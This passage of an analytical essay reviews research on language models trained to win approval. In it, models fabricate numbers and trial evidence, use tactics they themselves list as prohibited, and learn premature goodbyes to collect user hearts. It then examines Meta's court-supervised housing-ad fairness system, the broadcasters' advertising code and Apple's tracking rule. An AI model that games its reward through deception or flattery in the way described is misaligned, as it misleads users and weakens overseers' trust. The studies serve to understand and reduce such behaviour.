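El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a language model is trained to win customers, voters or likes. The title alludes to a Scott Alexander essay about competition that leaves everyone competing worse off. They used two models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, and were told to stay true to the source.

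For each product, the model wrote two pitches. GPT-4o mini played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who each commented on the pitches and chose one. One training method taught the model to write more like the pitch that most characters had chosen. The other method also taught it to predict their comments. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and used GPT-4o to classify whether each text was harmful.

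| What the judge looked for | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitch | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populist language in a campaign statement | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
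| Disinformation in a campaign statement | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Disinformation in a social media post | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Post that encourages unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

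Harm rose in nine of the ten rows of the table. The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, refers to Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so the two models' rates were closer after training.

Most of the increases are small enough to be due to chance. With 1,024 texts per version, the standard-error formula for A/B tests gives an interval of about −0.4 to +1.5 percentage points for Qwen's largest rise in misleading pitches. The interval for its 3.1-point rise in social media disinformation is 1.6 to 4.7, and Qwen's results on that task are the only increases in the table that clearly exceed the noise. Comparing the same products before and after training might be more precise. El and Zou's error margins reflect only how much GPT-4o's verdicts varied when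 it judged the same texts three times.

"Disinformation" also has an unusual meaning here. The judge flagged any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. This rule catches a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would miss a lie without numbers.

The paper's summary pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the gain was measured in Llama and both harms in Qwen. The reported gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 7.5% engagement boost means the trained model beat its original version 57.5% of the time.

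El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won at least as often on average, but the harm was less consistent. Populism and misleading pitches still increased, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0%. Campaign disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%, so models can evidently learn to win an audience without increasing every kind of harm.

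In one check, 38 people compared pairs of sales pitches by Llama. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated shoppers. The result is less certain than it looks because El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent, although they come from only 49 pairs of pitches. The check measured only persuasiveness, not whether people noticed or minded false claims.

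Deception can't explain most of Llama's 5.9-point gain with simulated shoppers. The share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, so even if each additional one had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only 0.3 points. The rest must come from better writing, or from exaggeration too mild for the judge to flag. A shop could probably discard the misleading pitches and keep nearly all the extra sales. By the same calculation, fabricated numbers could account for up to 3.1 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained on social media posts.

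### The missing control

El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but during training the competing pitch is the model's own second draft. If each shopper scores both drafts in her head and buys the higher-scoring one, asking her to rate them separately would usually produce the same winner and the same training, so the second pitch is a way of measuring approval. Competition would matter if another seller were also learning, so that a pitch that won last month lost this month. El and Zou report no test with a second learning seller, and no control trained on the same audience's approval without a competing pitch.

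It also lacks a control trained on randomly chosen drafts, which would show how much of the change comes from further training of any kind. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) shows why a control matters. Models trained on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became less truthful, but so did models trained on the same amount of text from Reddit.

Later work shows that a model can learn to deceive without a rival. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that probability, and nobody argued for the defense.

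Against a stubborn juror who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%, the smaller prosecutor at first raised that probability by 49 points and invented about one piece of evidence per trial. After 100 training steps, the prosecutor raised it by 86 points and invented more than six pieces per trial. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger gains, but training rewarded gains from fabrication equally. The trained models also became worse at recognizing invented evidence, so not all of the fabrication was deliberate deception.

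Telling the model which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect wore off as training continued. In some cases the model listed the prohibited tactics in its reasoning and then used them. Training it to spot fabrications made it nearly perfect at spotting them but no more honest. The most effective remedy was a penalty of 0.3 for each type of unacceptable tactic, so a tactic had to raise the chance of conviction by more than 30 percentage points to be worth using. This cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but it also limited gains in persuasiveness. The smaller model's effect on the juror grew by 27%, compared with about 75% under the original reward and a simpler prompt.

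*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines the reverse case, competition without training for approval, in a simulation where language models run rival vending-machine businesses for a year. It classified 12.6% of the 2,583 emails between the businesses as misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims. A misaligned email from a rival raised the odds of a misaligned reply by 65%, so a rival's behavior seems to matter. But falling revenue had no clear effect, and the study doesn't compare misconduct with and without competitors. High initial rates of deception also complicate such comparisons. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), models bidding against each other deceived at a rate above 84% before they had learned anything from competing.

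### Hearts from real users

Meta has tested a reward for approval on its own users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the signal is the heart that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same weights on helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test:

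| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so the strongest version gained only about 280 hearts per million replies, while saying "bye" in about 20,800 more messages. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. Safety scores also fell, partly because people rarely reward a refusal, even a correct one.

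Chai had rewarded replies from users, which made conversations longer. When Meta rewarded hearts, the training made its chatbot end conversations. Both companies rewarded a kind of approval, but the resulting behavior depended on which user action they counted. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Ratings can also favor conversations that may harm the user. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by agreeing that people were persecuting him. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up than average. This supports Williams and colleagues' assumption that a small minority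 of users will reward bad advice. It doesn't show that Claude learned to seek out such users, and thumbs-up come only from people who choose to rate.

The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy also appears with human audiences. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 17 models on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Extra training that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, though sometimes by only about two percentage points.

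### From a model's behavior to a company's choice

These experiments mostly vary one part of optimization scope, the objective. The models could already write anything, and a new reward was enough to produce tactics that nobody had specified, such as false bookings or premature goodbyes. None of the studies tests the same reward on a system with fewer possible actions, such as one that picks from ten approved pitches. Such a system could not invent a material for a watch case, but it could still learn which customers fall for the most exaggerated pitch. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

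Whether a company would choose such a reward depends partly on what customers do when they have alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. A company that didn't use such a reward might therefore lose users, as OpenAI feared in its Code Orange, but nearly half the participants preferred one of the other two chatbots.

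Some of that preference may be for good manners. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) found that people prefer replies that engage with their view even when the substance is the same, and argues that some tests wrongly count this as sycophancy. If so, a company could make its chatbot more pleasant without making it agree with everything. But it would have to check the chatbot's answers for errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmer models gave wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often, and 11 points more often when the user had stated a belief.

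El and Zou's human test gives a rough idea of what a shop might gain by adopting the trained model first. If two shops split their sales evenly and only one began using the model, that shop's share would rise to about 56% and the other's would fall to 44%. Once the other shop adopted it too, each would return to 50%, with slightly more misleading pitches. This resembles the trap in the economic models, but the simulation leaves out refunds, bad reviews and fines, and its shoppers never receive what they buy.

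Researchers, rather than managers under pressure from a rival, chose the rewards in all the simulations. Meta's experiment is closer to a business decision, and Han and colleagues present it as a way to serve real users better than paid raters' judgments can. They preferred the smaller weight on hearts and wrote that the false goodbyes put a "hard limit" on how far they would push the reward. Meta could see without any agreement with its competitors that a chatbot shouldn't keep saying goodbye, but it would have had more trouble noticing a flaw that users enjoyed.

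## Housing advertisements on Meta: a court-supervised limit

Someone who never sees an ad for an apartment can't know that software chose to show it to other people. Users therefore rarely complain about this kind of unfairness, and A/B tests of engagement don't measure it. In 2022 the US government got Meta to measure it in housing ads and to change how its software ranks them.

### How an auction picks an ad

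When a user is about to reach an ad slot, Meta runs an auction among the ads whose advertisers chose an audience that includes her. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) lists three ingredients: the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate (the chance that she does what the advertiser wants, such as clicking), and the quality of the ad, which depends partly on how often people hide it. The highest total wins:

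total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

Advertisers generally just set a budget, and Meta's software bids for them.

Suppose a landlord bids $2 per click for an ad, and the ad's quality adds 1 cent to its value in Meta's auction. Meta predicts that 3% of women and 2% of men will click, so the ad is worth 7 cents when the user is a woman and 5 cents when the user is a man. If the best rival ad is worth 6 cents in every auction, the landlord's ad reaches only women, although the landlord asked to reach both and the predictions differ by one percentage point.

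Other advertisers' bids can have the same effect. If the landlord's ad is worth 7 cents for every user, but rivals bid 8 cents to reach women and 6 cents to reach men, the ad reaches only men.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested both effects in *Discrimination through optimization* by spending more than $8,500 on Facebook ads. They first ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw it at very low budgets but under 45% at high budgets, presumably because women cost more to reach.

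The researchers then kept the budget and targeting the same and changed the content. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75% male, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90% female. Most of this difference was due to the pictures. To test whether viewers' reactions caused it, the researchers made some pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Among all US users, the audience was about 60% male for invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects and about 45% male for those of stereotypically female subjects. Viewers couldn't have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified them.

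Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to build audiences of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then tell viewers' race from Facebook's report of where an ad had run. With identical targeting, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male in the most extreme cases, while ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

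The Black share of the audience for housing ads ranged from 51% to 72%, with little difference by sex. The audience for a generic ad linking to Google was also about 72% Black, so a high share alone doesn't show that the software treated housing differently. The variation among the housing ads is better evidence, because they differed only in their content. Ali and colleagues caution that they ran too few ads to show how Facebook delivers housing ads in general.

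### The 2022 settlement

Meta had already stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting by age or gender, following a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups. For these ads, it also replaced Lookalike Audience, a tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's customers, with Special Ad Audience, which ignored age, gender and ZIP code. But other data can reveal much the same information, and an outside audit found that the new tool's audiences were still biased.

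The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. Meta denied any wrongdoing. U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* sets out the main terms:

- By the end of 2022, Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads.
- It had to build a system to reduce differences in sex, race and ethnicity between the people an advertiser targets and the people who see the ad.
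- An outside reviewer would check the results.
- Meta could not offer housing advertisers targeting options related to characteristics that the act protects, and had to notify the department before adding any new option.
- Meta had to pay a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum.

At its 2026 rate, Meta earns that much from advertising about every 15 seconds. The threat of a trial mattered more, since the department could have gone back to court if it found the new system inadequate. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets and on court oversight until June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays.

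### How the system adjusts bids

Meta calls its solution the Variance Reduction System. It works in five steps:

1. The system samples people from the eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have recently seen ads on Meta. People who have seen more ads count for more.
2. It takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surname and ZIP code, using census statistics.
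3. As the ad runs, it counts how many times each group has seen it. It adds random noise to these counts so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.
4. It compares each group's share of the ad's impressions with its share of the eligible audience. The gap, which Meta calls variance, is half the sum of the absolute differences.
5. Before later auctions, a model decides whether to raise or lower the ad's bid for the person who would see it.

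*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2023) describes the last step. The model receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and information on which groups have seen the ad too rarely, but not which group the user belongs to. It can therefore help correct the imbalance only if activity reveals something about sex and race, which is the kind of correlation that helped cause the imbalance.

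Suppose half of the landlord's eligible audience are women, but women account for 650 of the first 1,000 impressions. The gap is

½ × (|0.65 − 0.50| + |0.35 − 0.50|) = 0.15, or 15%

The system now multiplies the bid part of the total by 1.5 for men and 0.8 for women. In the earlier auctions, the ad's value for a man rises from 5 cents to 4 × 1.5 + 1 = 7 cents, which beats the rival's 6 cents. For a woman, it falls from 7 cents to 6 × 0.8 + 1 = 5.8 cents, which loses. Real auctions vary more, so suppose 550 of the next 1,000 impressions go to men and 450 to women. Women then have 1,100 of the 2,000 impressions, or 55%, and the gap falls to 5%.

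In a two-week A/B test, the system reduced the share of ads with a gap above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. A version that could only raise bids reduced it by 54% and 30%. The training reward adds impressions that go to groups that have seen the ad too rarely and subtracts impressions that go to other groups. It does not include clicks. Meta therefore left its main ad predictor in place and added a second learning system with a different objective to correct the predictor's results.

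### Targets and results

The agreement set a minimum share of housing ads that had to stay within a gap of 10%, and another for 5%. The targets rose during 2023. These figures, for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

| Gap | First target | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
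|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods. Guidehouse recalculated the percentages and got exactly the same results as Meta, but it used totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on invented users. The privacy noise raised the average gap for these users from 5.0% to 6.7%, so the noise makes Meta's results look worse on average.

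The rule for assigning race mattered more. Meta assigns a person to a racial group if the estimated probability that they belong to it is above 50%. When Guidehouse raised that threshold to 60%, the share of invented ads within the 10% limit dropped from 96.0% to 59.5%. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold as standard practice, and the invented data can't show how much real results would change. Still, whether Meta passes could depend on this threshold, which few outsiders would notice.

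### An independent test

For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), researchers bought 36 pairs of ads. The ads in each pair were identical, except that the researchers labelled one as a housing ad, which switches the system on. None really advertised housing, because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads. The ads covered a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and each had a one-day budget of $20.

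Without the system, the racial gap was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race. With it, the gap was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gap by sex was mostly small even without the system. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average results of the ads with the system on. This assumes that the system works, but their separate estimates of how many people from each group Meta had matched to accounts gave almost the same shares.

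Alongside the improvement, ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.0% more. For the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad in four of six comparisons. A housing ad could likewise pass the settlement's test by being shown less to everyone.

Imana and colleagues also split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. These campaigns generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Housing advertisers couldn't do this themselves because the settlement bars them from targeting by race or sex, but Meta could do it for them using its own estimates. The result suggests that at least part of the extra cost came from Meta's design and was avoidable.

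The settlement's measure has other weaknesses:

- It counts impressions instead of people. An ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has no gap at all.
- It counts every ad equally, whatever its size. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that the largest 19% of ads could account for 79% of impressions. Meta could in principle leave all of those uncorrected and still meet its 10% target for race. They present this as a loophole and don't accuse Meta of using it.
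- The baseline may hide past differences. Guidehouse describes weighting the eligible audience by how many housing ads each person has seen, while Imana and colleagues describe a count of all ads. If only housing ads count, a group that has seen few of them will have a smaller share of the baseline.

### Court supervision and voluntary restraint

Meta extended the system to job and credit ads without a legal duty to do so, which allows a rough comparison between required and voluntary limits. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label:

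| Label on the ad | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The voluntary version therefore did much less, though this was only one ad shown to three audiences, and Meta may use a different baseline for jobs and credit. Meta has published no targets for those categories, so outsiders can't tell how strong a correction it intended.

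The settlement applied only to Meta, so a landlord facing higher costs could have advertised elsewhere. No public account of the case reports that advertisers left, or that Meta objected because its rivals faced no such limit. Meta may have had little to lose, because a landlord with a $20 budget still pays Meta $20 if the ad reaches fewer people. The landlord bears the cost unless they spend less. A rule that reduced engagement across an entire feed would cost Meta far more.

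Supervision was due to end on June 27, 2026, along with Meta's promise to meet the targets. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the latest covering the summer of 2024. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since June 2026. The Fair Housing Act still applies, so switching the system off could expose Meta to another lawsuit.

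### Campaigns that run themselves

While the settlement restricted one kind of ad, advertisers of most other products were handing more decisions to software. Meta's Advantage+ tools can choose an ad's audience and placement, divide its budget and produce variations of its text and pictures. Google's Performance Max does similar work across Search, YouTube, Gmail and its other services. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Meta aimed to automate whole campaigns by the end of 2026. A business would supply a picture of its product and a budget, and software would make the ad and decide who sees it. For now, even with all of these tools, a business can still choose its own pictures or reject the software's.

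| Decision | Housing ad under the settlement | Fully automated campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible to see the ad | The advertiser, from a restricted list of options | Software |
| Who sees it | Software, with a correction for sex and race | Software |
| What it shows and says | The advertiser | Software |

Automation would also make a limit like the one on housing ads harder to apply. The Variance Reduction System compares the audience that sees an ad with the audience the advertiser intended to reach. If software also picks the intended audience, it can exclude a group before the comparison, which will then show no gap. The settlement guarded against this for housing by ending Special Ad Audience and requiring notice of new targeting options.

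Ali and colleagues found that a picture alone can change who sees an ad. Software that generates pictures could also show different ones to different groups, such as a luxury apartment to one group and a cheap apartment in the same building to another. If Meta counted both versions as one ad, each group could receive exactly its share of impressions while seeing a different offer.

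## Limits agreed among companies or set by an app store

The housing settlement applied only to Meta. When a limit also applies to a company's rivals, they can't take its customers by ignoring the limit. American television stations kept such a limit on advertising for thirty years.

### The broadcasters' code

In 1952 the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), a trade association, adopted a code for television. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982) reprints its last limits on advertising and promotions:

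| Minutes per hour | Stations affiliated with a network | Independent stations |
|---|---|---|
| Prime time (three evening hours) | 9.5, plus 0.5 for promotions | 14 |
| Most other times | 16 | 16 |
| Children's programs, weekends | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Children's programs, weekdays | 12 | 12 |

The code also limited how many breaks a program could have and how many ads could run in a row. Another rule prohibited advertising two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds.

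Stations could choose whether to subscribe to the code. About 65% did in 1978, and they accounted for 85% of viewing, according to Judge Harold Greene (1982), in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*. The association spent about $770,000 a year on an office that checked samples of stations' program logs. A station that persistently broke the rules could lose the right to display the association's seal, and an official testified that this threat had "its own inhibiting value." The association also told regulators that national advertisers had to follow the code to get their commercials on the networks.

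Compliance was uneven. Wicks (1989), in *The Effect of Market Structure, Profitability and Organization Size on Commercialization, Clutter*, reviews an NAB study that found 99.84% of broadcast hours were within the guidelines. Another study found that the three network affiliates in New York City averaged 13.5 minutes of ads and other non-program material per prime-time hour, although the code allowed only 9.5.

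### Fewer ads at a higher price

An agreement that spares viewers some ads also makes advertising scarcer. Suppose every station in a city cuts its ads from 14 minutes an hour to 10. In this invented example, each station gains viewers, and advertisers bid up the price of reaching each one by a quarter:

| | All stations at 14 minutes | All stations at 10 minutes | One station goes back to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
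| Viewers of the station | 100,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Price per viewer for a minute of ads | 1 cent | 1.25 cents | 1.25 cents |
| Station's revenue per hour | $14,000 | $15,000 | $17,500 |
| Revenue per viewer | 14 cents | 12.5 cents | 17.5 cents |

Every station gains from the agreement, but each would gain more by breaking it while the others complied, so someone has to check the logs. The collective cap on addictive features in the economic models creates the same incentive to cheat. Advertisers pay 25% more for each viewer they reach, and may pass some of the cost on to their customers.

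Viewers can lose too, if stations respond by making cheaper programs. In the example, an improvement that costs 13 cents for each viewer it attracts is worth making when stations run 14 minutes of ads, but not when they run 10. Beales (1980), in *Television Program Quality and Restrictions on the Number of Commercials*, used this effect to explain why a cartel of broadcasters might limit advertising time. In his model, competing stations spend more on programs than is best for the industry as a whole. They do not tend to run too many commercials for their own good, because each already loses viewers when it adds one. Stations could hardly enforce an agreement to make worse programs, since quality is difficult to measure, but a limit on commercials is easier to enforce because anyone can count them.

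Beales, who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, offered this as a theory, without evidence that the code had made programs worse. A limit on ads can also lead stations to improve their programs, if better programs attract many more viewers when there are few ads than when there are many.

Anderson (2005), in *Regulation of television advertising*, weighs the interests of viewers and advertisers together. A cap on ads is most likely to help when ads annoy viewers a lot and are worth little to advertisers. If stations already show fewer ads than is best for both groups combined, a cap makes things worse. A cap that cuts stations' revenue can also reduce the quality and variety of programs. This risk is greater when a government sets the cap than when stations choose it themselves.

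### The antitrust case

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1979) alleged that the code illegally restricted the supply of advertising time and suppressed price competition. It named buyers of advertising as the victims and did not mention harm to viewers.

In March 1982 Greene struck down only the rule against advertising two products in a short commercial. The rule forced a company with two products to promote to buy 60 seconds when 30 might have been enough, and small companies could least afford the extra time.

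American courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to restrict supply as illegal without examining its effects. Greene declined to apply that rule to the limits on minutes because television was unusual. There were few frequencies and only sixty minutes in an hour, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) expected stations not to run too many ads. Stations might therefore have sold no more time without the code. Greene wanted a trial to settle this and suggested comparing stations that subscribed to the code with stations that didn't. If the nonsubscribers ran just as many ads, the code probably wasn't restricting supply. If they charged less for similar time, the code probably was raising prices.

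The code's purpose was also in dispute. In 1963 its staff had written that a proposed reduction in prime time offered "obvious revenue opportunities for all." Code officials swore that they had only wanted to protect viewers from too much advertising.

The association argued that preventing excessive advertising was in the public interest. Greene ruled that this was no defense, even if true. In 1978 the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument from engineers who had agreed not to bid against each other on price, supposedly to protect public safety. A court could consider only an agreement's effect on competition, and exceptions for other public benefits had to come from Congress.

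The two sides settled in July 1982, before the trial took place. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) says the settlement gave the government nearly everything it could have won in court. For ten years from that November, the association could not set or even suggest limits on the amount, length or placement of television advertising. Individual broadcasters could still set their own limits, and they could jointly ask Congress or a regulator to impose one on everybody.

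The settlement covered only the advertising rules, but the association dropped the whole code, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'We'll be right back, after these many words'*. No court decided whether the time limits were legal, though later accounts sometimes describe the case as a ruling against them. Anderson and Coate (1999), for example, write in *Market Provision of Public Goods* that the practice "was declared to violate the antitrust laws."

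### Advertising after 1982

During the case, the association predicted that ending the code would lead to either much more advertising or federal regulation. The Justice Department expected competition, including new competition from cable and videotape, to keep advertising down. *U.S. removes restriction on adverts* (The Press, 1982) reported that the three big networks expected no immediate change.

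No consistent series of measurements covers the whole period. The later figures here come from The Spokesman-Review's *Non-Program Material Grabs Time* and NextTV's *Clutter rules the airwaves*:

| Period | What the figure covers | Non-program time per prime-time hour |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1982 | The code's limit for network affiliates | 10:00 |
| Before the code ended | Three affiliates in New York City | 13:30 |
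| November 1995 | Broadcast networks | 14:43 |
| November 1996 | Broadcast networks | 15:21 |
| November 2000 | ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox | 16:17 |
| November 2001 | ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox | 16:08 |

By 2001, non-program time was about six minutes above the code's limit, but less than three minutes above what New York stations had actually been showing. These figures are averages, and programs varied widely, from about 13 minutes an hour to 21 in November 1999, Anderson and Coate report. The increase continued later, at least for commercials, which rose from 13 minutes and 25 seconds of a typical hour on the broadcast networks in 2009 to 14 minutes and 15 seconds in 2013, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV networks load up on commercials* (2014).

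The association was therefore right about the direction of the change, but the figures don't show that the end of the code caused it. The FCC also removed its own 16-minute guideline when it deregulated commercial television in 1984, and cable channels multiplied. By 2009 cable networks showed more commercials per hour than broadcast networks, so the new competition did not produce the restraint the Justice Department had expected.

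The case had a clearer effect on the length of ads. The president of Alberto-Culver, which makes hair products, had objected to the two-product rule when the association considered it in the 1960s. In 1984, two years after the rule ended, the company began buying 30-second slots and splitting them between two products. By October 1985, all three networks were running such ads, which made up 4–5% of prime-time advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *15-Second Ads* (1985).

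The code's limits on breaks and consecutive ads had also made 30 seconds the effective minimum for a commercial. In August 1985 CBS became the first network to sell single 15-second slots, though only in very short programs such as its news breaks. ABC followed in September. Its president, George Newi, opposed the wider use of 15-second ads and said ABC would adopt them on a large scale only "because of the market influence." If the code had been holding back competition, we would expect a reluctant network to start following a rival in this way. But advertisers also wanted a cheaper alternative to 30-second slots, and shorter ads don't have to mean more advertising time.

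Showing more commercials can make it seem as if there is more advertising time, even when there isn't. In a survey of 5,600 adults for ABC and an advertising agency, people couldn't tell how long commercials were and assumed that more of them meant less program. They blamed the advertisers, which would weaken a network's incentive to limit the number of commercials.

In 1990 Congress restored one part of the code by law. *47 USC 303a* limited advertising in children's programs to 12 minutes an hour on weekdays, the same as the code, and 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends, one minute more than the code had allowed. Stations had no reason to fear an antitrust suit for obeying it.

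### Apple's limit on tracking

A company that controls access to a device can impose a limit without anyone else's agreement. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, a rule it calls App Tracking Transparency. Until then, apps could normally read an advertising number unique to each phone. If Instagram and a shoe shop's app both recorded that number, Meta could learn that someone who saw an ad for shoes later bought a pair. If the user refuses permission, an app can't read the number, and Apple prohibits apps from using substitutes for it.

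The rule took away some of the results that Meta's advertising system learned from. Suppose 100 people buy shoes after seeing an ad. Fifty of them use iPhones, and 40 of those refuse tracking, so Meta can link only 60 of the sales to the ad. The relative margin of error on an estimated sales rate therefore grows by about 29% (√(100/60) ≈ 1.29). The missing buyers also differ from the rest, since they all own iPhones.

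*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, by Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, describes an experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Without data from outside Meta, the typical cost of gaining a customer through an ad rose from about $44 to $60, or 37%. Small advertisers were among those hurt most. Apple's rule probably had a smaller effect on the average advertiser, because Meta still received data from Android phones and from iPhone users who agreed to tracking.

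In February 2022 David Wehner, then Meta's finance chief, estimated that Apple's rule would cost the company about $10 billion that year, or almost 9% of its 2021 advertising revenue. Meta had campaigned against the rule and had reason to emphasize the damage. Its advertising revenue fell slightly in 2022, from about $115 billion to $114 billion. But Meta was also moving users to Reels, which earned less from ads than its older feeds. In 2023 its advertising revenue rose to about $132 billion with Apple's rule still in force.

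Meta responded by relying more on prediction. It encouraged shops to send sales records directly from their computers, used models to estimate the sales it could no longer see, and expanded automated ad campaigns in which software picks the audience. Its capital spending rose from about $19 billion in 2021 to $32 billion in 2022, largely for AI computing. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, since recommending videos from strangers also takes a lot of computing power.

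Apple's rule narrowed one of the five parts of optimization scope, the data, and only for advertising. Instagram could still use data on how long people watched a video in its own app, and the rule didn't change the objective, time horizon or human checks. The action space grew because advertisers let Meta's software make more choices for them. It's hard to say that the system had less freedom overall after the rule, although it had less data about people who refused tracking.

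Apple's rule is easier to enforce than the broadcasters' code, because Apple can remove an app from the App Store for breaking it. But the company that sets the limit can also benefit from it. Apple sells advertising in the App Store, where it can see what people download without tracking them across other companies' apps.

European competition authorities objected to how Apple had designed the rule, but not to its aim of protecting privacy. France's authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy's fined it about €98.6 million that December. Apple's prompt didn't satisfy European privacy law, so other companies' apps had to ask for consent twice, which both authorities found disproportionate. Apple had warned in October 2025 that it might have to withdraw the feature in Europe, but the feature was still in place there at the end of the year.

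### Talks about slowing AI

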